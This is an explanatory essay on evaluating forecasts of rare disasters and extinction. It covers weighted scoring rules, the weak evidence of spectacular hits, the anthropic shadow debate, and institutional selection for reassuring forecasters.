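Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved the general theorem behind these results in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. If you multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the product is no longer proper. The forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes multiplied by the weight and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

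For a disaster that either happens or does not, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *p*, and her audience gives disaster years a weight of *w*₁ and quiet years a weight of *w*₀. Write *S*(*q*, 1) and *S*(*q*, 0) for the penalties, under some strictly proper rule, for having reported *q* when the disaster happens and when it does not. Her expected penalty is

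$$w_1\,p\,S(q,1) + w_0\,(1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

Dividing this by *w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*) does not change which report is best, because that sum does not depend on *q*. After the division the two coefficients add up to 1. The expression is now the ordinary expected penalty of somebody who believes that the probability of disaster is

$$q^* = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}$$

Under a proper rule, someone who believes *q*\* does best to report *q*\*, so the forecaster does too, although she believes *p*. The odds of *q*\* are the odds of *p* multiplied by the relative weight on disasters. If she believes the chance of disaster is 2 percent, her odds are 1 to 49. If disasters count 20 times as heavily as quiet years, her best report has odds of 20 to 49, or 29 percent.

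| How the audience counts | Best report for someone who believes 2% |
|---|---|
| Only disaster years | 100% |
| Disaster years 20 times as heavily | 29% |
| All years equally | 2% |
| Quiet years 20 times as heavily | 0.1% |
| Only quiet years | 0% |

Praising warners after a crash and praising reassurers in calm times are therefore the same error in opposite directions. The fourth row is the reassurer's forecast from the last section, so when an audience gives quiet years twenty times as much attention, a forecaster who privately agrees with the warner has a reason to speak like the reassurer. The blog list of 33 failed environmental predictions has the same fault as a magazine profile of the man who called the crash, because both choose their cases by how the predictions turned out.

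These weights can distort public debate even if every forecaster is honest. If editors and employers pick the forecasters with the best weighted scores, they will choose people who sincerely believe 29 percent or 0.1 percent. When the weights are moderate and a listener knows them, she can work backward from a strategic report of 29 percent to a belief of 2 percent. She cannot do this in the first and last rows, because every forecaster there who is less than certain has the same best report.

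*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses a supermarket example to illustrate the problem with scoring only quiet years. A forecast of an item's average daily sales is always above zero, even if hardly anyone buys it. So if a manager checks only the items that sold nothing today, every forecast for them was too high, however good the forecasting system is. Disaster forecasts scored only in quiet years have the same problem, since any probability above zero looks too high when nothing has happened.

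Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast, which amounts to checking calibration. The manager would take all the items forecast to sell about ten and check whether they sold ten on average. Lerch and colleagues also consider grouping by forecast sound and advise against grouping by outcome. For public warnings, this means choosing which warnings to score before looking at their outcomes, and including those that came true.

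Tichy writes that a prediction of financial crisis goes unnoticed while the economy does well, so it does the forecaster no harm, and that it brings interviews and book sales if the crisis comes. Critics of failed prophecies, by contrast, hold every expired warning against its author. Both can be right about different people. An obscure economist who predicts a crash every January risks little, but someone may be keeping a list of a famous economist's old predictions.

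### Why a spectacular hit can be a bad sign

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told a meeting at the International Monetary Fund that the United States faced a housing bust and a nasty recession. He had been dismissed as a crank, but when both came he became a celebrity, nicknamed Dr. Doom. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, listed some of his later predictions. Roubini said that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80. He also said that the S&P 500 stock index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. Keohane chose these examples because they were misses, so his list is also selected on the outcome and cannot settle how good a forecaster Roubini is.

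Complete records are more informative. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. They supported this claim with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from a Wall Street Journal survey that asks about 50 economists every six months to predict inflation and other economic figures. According to Keohane, they used the predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20 percent above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record of predicting extreme outcomes had a worse record overall.

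In a survey of economic forecasts, the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. According to Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that economist's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another participant, Sung Won Sohn, visited a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people had money to spend and raised his forecasts for 2005. He came first in the survey that year, after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rankings.

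Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that forecasters who "overreact to signals" are more likely to do so. They make many extreme predictions, and a few come true.

Correctly predicting a crash can count against a forecaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash happens in 2 percent of years. A careful forecaster predicts a crash about once in fifty years and is right half the time, so she predicts half of all crashes. A reckless one predicts a crash in three years out of four, at random, and so predicts three quarters of them. If there are equally many forecasters of each type, 60 percent of those who predicted any given crash are reckless. Their hits make them look slightly better than the careful forecasters, but they also raise about 73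 false alarms per century, compared with one, which quickly shows that they are reckless.

In the 2013 interview, Denrell makes the stronger claim that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". That goes too far. In the last section, one disaster shifted the odds between warner and reassurer by a factor of 20. That shift was legitimate because both had stated a probability for every year and all those years counted. A hit is weak evidence of competence, or evidence of recklessness, when the rest of the record is missing.

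The survey data are also a limited guide to disasters. They cover only three years, and a figure 20 percent away from the consensus falls well short of a catastrophe. The figure of 41.5 percent describes one economist. The period ended before the crash of 2008, so the overall records that Denrell and Fang used are weak evidence of how bold and cautious forecasters would compare over a period that included a crash. Using the study to dismiss everyone who warns of disaster would mean scoring them only on quiet years.

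### Emphasizing disasters without distorting the forecasts

An official in charge of flood defenses has good reason to care more about forecasts of floods than about forecasts of ordinary days. Statisticians can emphasize disasters and still keep the score proper by assigning weights to parts of the forecast in advance and scoring every case.

Suppose that forecasters state a full probability distribution for a river's highest level next year. For any level *z*, the distribution implies a probability that the river will not rise above *z*, and this probability can get a Brier score. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up these Brier scores over all levels. The threshold-weighted version, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed, adds them up with weights:

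$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

*F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the river stays at or below *z*, *y* is the level it actually reached, and the symbol after the minus sign equals 1 if *y* was at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. The official can set the weight *w*(*z*) to 1 for levels above the top of the dike and 0 for levels below it. Differences between forecasts of low water then have no effect on the score. Every year is still scored, so a forecaster who gives high probability to floods is penalized in each year without one.

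The *censored likelihood score* serves the same purpose using logarithms. If the river tops the dike, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the level it reached. If the river stays below the top, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability she gave to that outcome.

In the simulation, both scores ranked the forecasters correctly again. With weight only on values above 1.64, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood scores were 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205. In the American economic data, the model with changing volatility again scored best in most comparisons. These scores require probability distributions, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for single-number forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts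 for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since described one, which also builds the emphasis on extremes into the scoring function and keeps the ordinary cases.

Weighted scores add nothing when a question has only two answers. If the forecast is just a probability of disaster, the censored likelihood score is the log score, and the threshold-weighted CRPS with a single threshold is the Brier score. Weighted scores help when disasters vary in size and forecasters disagree about the sizes. A warner at 2 percent and a reassurer at 0.1 percent disagree only about how likely a disaster is, so weighted scores don't help compare them.

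Even where weighting could be useful, weighted scores can be worse than the ordinary log score at identifying the better forecaster, as described in the last section. Lerch and colleagues then designed an experiment to favor weighted scores. They drew samples of 100 from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, which made extremes fairly likely. One forecast was a normal distribution, under which extremes are much rarer. The other was an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution, so it was closer to the truth and should have scored better. As they raised the threshold above which outcomes carried weight, the weighted tests picked the better forecast less and less often, until they almost never did. Tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score increasingly picked the worse one.

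This happened because none of the 100 observations exceeded a high enough threshold. The scores then depended only on how much probability each forecaster had given to the extreme region, with less probability earning a better score. In a companion experiment, the true distribution had the thin tail, and the same two tests seemed to improve as the threshold rose. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this improvement had the same cause, since the better forecast was also the one that gave extremes less probability. However, a later working paper, *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules*, reports that tests using its censoring method have favorable power for comparing forecasts in a region of interest.

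That disagreement concerns records with some observations in the region. When no disaster has occurred, weighting the scores cannot help. Doubling every score over thirty quiet years doubles the reassurer's lead, but the evidence still favors him by 1.8 to 1, because it comes from the same thirty years.

### When nobody is left to count the disaster

An audience that ignores quiet years or disasters can start counting them. But it will never be able to count a terminal catastrophe, so the weight *w*₁ in the formula for *q*\* must be zero. The forecaster's best report is then zero for every belief short of certainty, whether they privately think the risk is one in a million or one in three.

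Because forecasts of extinction can be scored only if people survive, a proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to report the risk honestly. It rewards understatement, and the reward is larger for forecasters who believe the risk is higher. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a 5 percent chance of dying out by 2100. Under the log score, if people survive, her penalty is 0.05 for reporting 5 percent and zero for reporting no risk. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50 percent and reports it gets a penalty of 0.69. Reporting no risk is penalized infinitely only if humanity dies out, and then nobody is left to receive the penalty.

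A disaster that leaves survivors can raise a milder form of the problem, because the survivors may never score the old forecasts. If there were only a one in ten chance that anyone would score forecasts after a nuclear war, *w*₁ would be a tenth of *w*₀, and a forecaster who believed the risk was 5 percent would do best to report about 0.5 percent.

Forecasters have motives besides scores. Many say what they think because they are honest, or because they hope a warning will help prevent the disaster. Experts and superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6 and 1 percent, respectively, though both would have scored better by saying zero in any world where someone survives to score them. Other rewards can favor exaggeration. Denrell mentions television ratings as an incentive for bold predictions, and a forecaster who warns of extinction can get attention long before anyone knows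 the outcome. But she can never be vindicated as Roubini was in 2007, after being dismissed as a crank. After an extinction, nobody could penalize the forecasters who said zero, so any substitute for that penalty, such as a bet, has to pay out beforehand.

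## Whether survival is evidence against those who warned of extinction

Anyone who looks back at a warning of human extinction will find that it did not come true, however accurate its estimate of the risk was. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that failed predictions should not reassure us for this reason. Only survivors can judge doomsday preachers, so for all we know the preachers "may be great at their job". If survivors would see the same evidence whatever the true risk was, it seems they can learn nothing from it, and failed extinction warnings don't support predictions of safety.

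A well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie suggests, however, that survival can be evidence. A prisoner stands in front of a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire, and he survives. Fifty experts are far more likely to all miss if they mean to, so his survival is excellent evidence that they wanted to spare him. He would be foolish to ignore that evidence just because he could not have observed his own death.

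Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, turns the same intuition into a bet. You pick one of two guns at random, point it at yourself and pull the trigger. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You survive and must play again. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you hold, you shouldn't care whether you keep it or switch. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one chance in 1,000, because she is certain to use the dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments that the survivor learns nothing, conceded that his position looked incoherent, though he was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

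### The case for discounting survival

Around 2000, some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's survival through billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays does not show that the collider was safe, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have not been destroyed. Even if something sterilized the average cosmic neighborhood every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in a place that had been lucky so far, and our prospects would be bleak.

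They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's own survival. The other planets of the solar system are still there, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old, so black holes and exotic matter are not destroying planets or stars at a high rate. Such evidence is not available for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them.

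For that case Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed. If sterilizing events happen at random, on average once every *τ* years, a region is still intact after *t* years with probability *e* to the power −*t*/*τ*. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* after the Big Bang. The formation times that observers find for their own planets then follow

$$f^*(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

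When the average interval *τ* is short, almost all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom could reject a *τ* below 2.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 percent confidence. Their result is reassuring about colliders, because the same kinds of collisions happen far more often in nature. As they point out, it does not apply to disasters that need human technology, such as nuclear annihilation or engineered microbes.

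Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the effect its name. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as the eruption of a supervolcano has probability *P* of happening during some past period, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. People can be alive today because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or because there was one and humanity came through, which has probability *PQ*. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is

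$$\Pr(\text{eruption} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

This is smaller than *P*. Ćirković and colleagues divide *P* by it to get an "overconfidence parameter":

$$\eta = \frac{P}{PQ/(1-P+PQ)} = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}$$

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has one chance in ten of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 that had no eruption, 550 planets would still have inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. The formula divides the share of planets still inhabited, 0.55, by the chance of survival, 0.1, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Ćirković had already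 published the same formula and example in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say we should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history when the event would certainly kill everybody. They argue that the record of impact craters cannot show how rare 100-kilometer objects are, because nobody will ever find the crater of one that hit the Earth in the last million years. They make an exception for evidence from other sources. Astronomers can count the stars near the Sun, for example, and work out how seldom one would pass close enough to throw the Earth out of its orbit.

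A third group, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), applied the idea to our own species in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They estimated the natural risk of extinction, excluding human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If extinction has a constant probability *μ* per year, the chance of lasting that long is about *e* to the power −200,000*μ*. Surviving this long is therefore about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000.

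But a species may need a long time before it has members who can date fossils and estimate risks. Those members would find a long safe period behind them, however dangerous the world was. To allow for this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated the ratio taking it as given that humans survived long enough to study their own past. If that took 150,000 years, only the remaining 50,000 count as evidence, and the ratio falls from a million to one to about 33 to one. If it took the full 200,000 years, the record provides no evidence about the risk.

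### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that all three analyses make the same mistake. His starting case, Supervolcano, extends the model of Ćirković and colleagues over many periods. One Earthling lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack is the *n*th Earthling, for some large *n*. He knows *Q* but not *P*, and he works out from the geological record how often eruptions have happened. Life survived all of them, or Jack would not exist. Thomas concludes that Jack should still believe that *P* is close to the frequency he observes.

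Analogies make the opposite answer appealing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns next to nothing about the smaller ones. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, just as Sarah could not have caught a small fish, so he too seems to learn nothing about fatal eruptions.

Thomas then supposes that somebody carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. Now the wide holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, so her inability to catch one does not explain why her evidence is weak in the original story. It is weak because the net would have had wide holes whatever lived in the pond.

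A familiar example of survivorship bias works the same way. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were bad. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. In Jack's case, the existence of an *n*th Earthling corresponds to the holes in the net. Whether an *n*th Earthling exists does depend on the eruption rate, because a long line of generations is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

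To show how Jack should reason, Thomas begins with a case where nobody's life is at stake. Jacob wants to know how often a coin lands heads, so he flips it *n* times and gets *k* heads. His dog Gemma barks with a known probability, 1 − *q*, each time she sees heads. This time she never barks. If the coin's chance of heads is *p*, the probability of what Jacob saw and heard is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \times q^k$$

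The factor for the dog's silence, *q* to the power *k*, does not contain *p*, so it lowers the probability of the evidence equally under every hypothesis about the coin. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, and he should believe the chance of heads is close to the observed frequency. This is also Jack's situation, with eruptions in place of heads and extinction in place of barking. Crisford had made the same point with a planet on which each catastrophe might turn the sky permanently green. People there who see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but they should still estimate the rate by counting the catastrophes they have had.

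Jacob, unlike Jack, would have been alive to observe an eruption. To address this difference, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives at the same time as Jack but on Mars, which faces no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth's history and could have found that everyone there had died. Because she can learn of any eruption, she can reason as Jacob does and should believe that *P* is close to the observed frequency.

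Jack and Jill can then pool everything they know. Both know how eruptions work, how many there have been, that Jack is the *n*th Earthling and that Jill is the *n*th Martian. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". They differ only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why "I am Jack" would be more likely if eruptions were common than if they were rare, so knowing it cannot change Jack's estimate, and he should believe what Jill believes.

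### Where the factor of 5.5 goes

Thomas does not dispute the arithmetic behind the 5.5. People who survive in a dangerous world do tend to find too few eruptions in their past. He makes three claims about what follows from this.

- The fact that life has survived so long is evidence that the rate of potentially fatal events is low.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency points to a true rate higher than that frequency.
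- The two effects cancel, so the whole record supports a true rate close to the observed one.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Jack knows that humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving an eruption, and that the Earth has been through 11 periods with exactly one eruption. He compares the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is one half per period, as in the example of Ćirković and colleagues, with the hypothesis that it is one in eleven, the frequency he observes.

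| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower chance, 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 10% | Higher chance, 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | Lower chance, 72 to 1 |

If a coin lands heads once in 11 flips, the result favors a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a fair coin by the same 72 to 1. The anthropic shadow is in the middle row, and anyone who reads only that row will think the danger is five times greater than it looks. Thomas compares this to *base-rate neglect*, as when a patient alarmed by a positive medical test forgets how rare the disease is.

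The same correction repairs the other two analyses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers, but that fact is evidence that humans survived long enough to do so. When Thomas includes it, the likelihood of each extinction rate is the same as before Snyder-Beattie's adjustment, apart from a constant factor, and the million-to-one ratio returns. In the third analysis, no vacuum decay has reached us in the roughly 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. If we treat this as an ordinary clean record, the rule of three excludes an average interval shorter than about 4.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence. That limit is nearly twice the 2.5 billion years that Tegmark and Bostrom got by setting survival aside.

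If a kind of catastrophe has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, which is very likely an underestimate of its probability. Thomas agrees, but says the underestimate has nothing to do with observers. Somebody who sees a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should think the chance of heads is close to zero, but probably a little above it.

### The Cold War under two theories of observers

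Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, used an example about nuclear war to check whether Thomas's conclusion depends on which view one takes. In the example, humanity's habits and institutions make a cold war either very dangerous, with a 99 percent chance of ending in extinction, or fairly safe, with a 10 percent chance. These two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and in half of all possible worlds no cold war happens. A billion people live before the period of the cold war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. You find yourself living after a cold war.

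According to the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if someone had first picked a possible world according to its probability and then picked you at random from the people in it. Before you look at the date, the chance that you are in a dangerous world is 50 percent. Learning that you live after a cold war rules out every world that died out and every world that had no cold war. That leaves the 1 percent of dangerous worlds and the 90 percent of safe worlds that survived a cold war. In each of these, half the people live afterward, so the random pick does not change the worlds' relative probabilities. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 that your world is safe, and the probability that it is dangerous falls to 1.1 percent.

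The *self-indication assumption* weights possible worlds by the number of people they contain. A world that dies out has half as many people, so it counts half as much, which lowers the starting chance of a dangerous world from 50 percent to 43.6 percent. But once you look at the date, every world that is still possible contains two billion people, so the weights are equal and the odds are again 90 to 1.

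This also resolves the puzzle about those who warned of extinction. Suppose 500 dangerous worlds and 500 safe ones each have a cold war, and 5 of the dangerous worlds and 450 of the safe ones survive. In all 455, the survivors find that the warnings were mistaken. In 450 of them, the survivors would also be right to think that their world was one of the safe ones. Survival is therefore evidence that the danger was low, even though every surviving population sees the same outcome.

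The ratio of 90 to 1 is large only because the two hypotheses are far apart. If the dispute had been between a 20 percent and a 10 percent chance of extinction, surviving the Cold War would favor the lower figure by 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1.

### What a defender of the shadow has to believe

Crisford looked for assumptions that would save the anthropic shadow. One is that we should never be surprised to exist, because we could not have observed anything else. Survival would then favor no hypothesis about the risk. But the prisoner would also learn nothing when fifty marksmen missed, and the player with two guns would have no reason not to switch. Physicists who argue that there are many universes because the laws of nature look finely tuned for life would have to give up that argument.

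The other rescue assumes a very large number of inhabited planets. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of some group of observers, your *reference class*. Suppose the class contains only observers who live exactly one million years into their planet's history. However deadly the catastrophes are, some planets will last that long by luck, and every member of the class lives on one of them, so finding yourself on a surviving planet is no evidence about the rate. In the example with 11 periods, this removes the first row of the table but keeps the second, so Jack should favor the higher chance by 3.9 to 1.

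Crisford objects that this depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class. If the class also includes people who lived earlier on their planets, the share of its members who live a million years in depends on how many planets survived that long. Survival then counts as evidence again and cancels the bias. The narrow class is also hard to define outside a toy model. It might contain everyone whose planet is 4.5 billion years old, everyone who lives 3.7 billion years after life began, or everyone who lives 100,000 years after language began. Bostrom himself has written that conclusions of this kind deserve scientific respect only if they do not depend much on the choice of reference class. He rejected the *doomsday argument* on that ground. It holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise we would be unusually early among all the people who will ever live. Crisford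 thinks the shadow also depends too much on the choice of class.

Rose (2024) presented Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and readers debated the argument there. A commenter named Trammell considered a case with two periods, in which the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent. Trammell calculated that people alive in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of about 36 percent under either assumption about observers. Lukas Finnveden replied that with two such planets, the self-sampling assumption gives 38.5 percent. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50 percent, so most of the update remains. Trammell attributed the difference between 36 and 38.5 percent to the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing. Both agreed that a reference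 class limited to one stage of history would probably produce a real shadow, and that Ćirković and colleagues had never argued for such a class.

Will Howard raised a different objection in the same discussion. A player draws balls from a jar, and a red ball means extinction. A player who survives an unknown number of rounds must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10 percent risk. Everyone who reaches that choice has seen only green balls, however many red ones the jar contains. Howard concluded that survivors who trusted their record would draw again even when the jar was dangerous. He later simulated the game, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy in the cases he tried, and withdrew the objection. Some survivors are misled, but many more survivors come from jars with few red balls.

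The anthropic shadow still has defenders. In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), written before Thomas's paper, Turchin accepted it but thought that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future only by a factor of ten to a hundred, leaving millions of years. He worried more that a sterilizing catastrophe might be long overdue, so that an unexpectedly small human action could trigger it. In the forum discussion, Scott Alexander thought the narrow reference class might be no stranger than other assumptions people have to make in this field.

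Thomas's argument depends on a premise that an opponent can reject. He holds that when we know the chance of an event, we should in ordinary situations believe the event is that likely. Some theories of self-location imply instead that if a coin flip will determine how many people come into existence, those numbers should affect how likely we think each result is. Thomas expects his premise to be controversial. But someone who rejects it to defend the anthropic shadow has trouble with coin flips as well as volcanic eruptions, which seems a strong reason to accept it. On present arguments, then, survival is evidence against those who warned of extinction.

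### How much credit survival earns

If Thomas is right, reassurers can cite humanity's survival so far as evidence for their view, and warners cannot dismiss it as something we were bound to observe. But it is usually only weak evidence, like any other period without a predicted disaster. Russell gave humanity one chance in four of reaching the end of the century, so survival to that point favors, by 4 to 1, a reassurer who was certain of it. Superforecasters and domain experts will be even harder to separate, because they put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and 6 percent respectively. If people are still here in 2100, their survival will favor the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.94, and a listener who had trusted both groups equally should then be 51 percent confident in the superforecasters.

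How much survival proves also depends on how long the danger has existed. Two hundred thousand years without extinction put the natural risk below about 1 in 67,000 a year at 95 percent confidence, if the risk has been constant. That record refutes any claim that asteroids and volcanoes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out every year. For a ten-year-old technology, only the last ten years count, so survival is still weak evidence about its risk.

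Survivors can also look for disasters that killed many people but not everyone. Taylor reports a remark by Michael Vassar that nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everybody, so in a world very prone to it, most people would live after at least one nuclear exchange and would find the traces. We find none, which is further evidence against a very high risk of nuclear war. The shadow does not weaken this evidence, because an exchange would have left survivors to observe it.

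A list of failed extinction warnings can make the evidence from survival look much stronger than it is. If fifty people had repeated Russell's forecast in 1963, a critic could list fifty failures today, but humanity survived those decades only once, so the evidence against their shared view would still be 4 to 1. The evidence does accumulate when the warnings are about separate dangers. If ten unrelated dangers had each carried a 20 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving all ten would have been about 11 percent. Survival is therefore evidence of about 9 to 1 against the claim that all ten warners were right, though it does not show which of them exaggerated.

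## How institutions reward reassurance and punish false alarms

Thirty years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that an official who predicted safety judges danger better than one who warned of disaster. But a ministry that promotes on their records will choose the one who predicted safety. That official then helps choose the next recruits, so a flaw in the scoring can change who holds the jobs.

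Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) illustrates this with a fable. A queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and she founds a learned society to warn her. Some members study the color of the lava and the smell of the sulfur, which change only slightly before an eruption. Others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. Now and then an honest vulcanologist reports that the lava looks odd, the queen panics, and the volcano doesn't erupt. She punishes whoever raised the alarm, grumbles at those who were unsure, and promotes those who were confident that all was well. After five hundred years, every adviser consults the rock. They are still reassuring the reigning queen when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

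The fable gives no rate for alarms, so suppose the honest vulcanologists never miss an eruption, but each raises an alarm in one year out of twenty because harmless changes in the lava often mislead them. About 49 of every 50 alarms are then false. If a vulcanologist loses her job after a false alarm, and those who remain recruit people like themselves, the honest share of the society falls from one half to 18 percent in thirty years and to less than 1 percent in a century. By then the queen has dismissed nearly all the people who would have caught every eruption, and there is a 90 percent chance that the volcano has not yet erupted.

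Alexander also suggests laziness and social pressure as causes. The pressure exists because it is humiliating to be wrong where a rock would have been right. A disaster does not always correct the selection either. In another of his fables, a port's weatherman always says no hurricane is coming. When one kills many people, the businessmen, journalists and politicians who enjoyed his forecasts defend him, and he keeps his post.

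### Ten experts and one rock

Alexander's second worry is *false consensus*. A listener knows that a certain kind of disaster happens 1 time in 1,000. She consults several experts, who all claim to have further evidence that it won't happen, and she lowers her estimate to 1 in 100,000. If the experts were only repeating the base rate, her estimate should have stayed at 1 in 1,000.

Someone who asks ten experts whether a disaster is coming, and hears "no" from each, can be badly misled even if she gives each answer little weight. If she treats the answers as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of just under 1.6 to 1 in favor of safety, the ratios multiply to 100 to 1, and she lowers her odds of disaster a hundredfold. But an expert who always says "no" would say it whether or not a disaster was coming, so the true ratio is 1 to 1, however many such experts she asks.

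In the queen's society, how strongly a "no" indicates a quiet year depends on how many of the remaining members are honest. When half are honest, a "no" from a member picked at random favors a quiet year by about 1.95 to 1. After thirty years of dismissals the ratio is 1.2 to 1, and after a century it is 1.006 to 1. Over that time the queen probably hears "no" more often and with more confidence, even as it becomes almost useless as evidence.

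Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the essay at length and answered it in *Rock is Strong*, thinks listeners are mostly to blame for this. Anyone who knows that a simple rule is right 99.9 percent of the time should expect experts to know it too, and should hardly become more confident when they agree with it. An unprompted reassurance from an expert might even be a reason to worry slightly more. If experts agree with a rule that is right only 90 percent of the time, he would become substantially more confident, because they have at least confirmed that he is looking at the right class of events. That is reasonable if the experts checked, but the listener has to find out whether they did.

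### The case for the rock

Mowshowitz's main reply is that the simple rule is a strong baseline, and people who ignore it often do worse. A security guard who thinks each noise is as likely as not to be a burglar would benefit from a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it, as long as he still gets up when he hears things being smashed.

Alexander's doctor, who tells every patient to take two aspirin, is easier to defend than she seems. By Mowshowitz's estimate, she sees 160,000 patients in forty years and misses three cancers, one of them untreatable. Saving the other two patients would have meant investigating 80,000 people for each life saved, with many needless tests and treatments. The port's weatherman may also be right to dismiss hurricane warnings. If a warning means only a 2 percent chance of a hurricane, the town may lose more by canceling voyages than by ignoring warnings.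 If it means a 20 percent chance, Mowshowitz agrees that the weatherman should probably be fired.

He also doubts that such rules are as accurate, or as easy to follow, as Alexander supposes. "Your strange idea is wrong" is almost always right about perpetual motion machines but much less reliable about proposed Covid treatments, and somebody has to decide which ideas count as strange. A futurist who gives every upheaval a probability near zero will score badly under a proper scoring rule once one happens, but this requires somebody to keep score until then, and the queen doesn't keep score.

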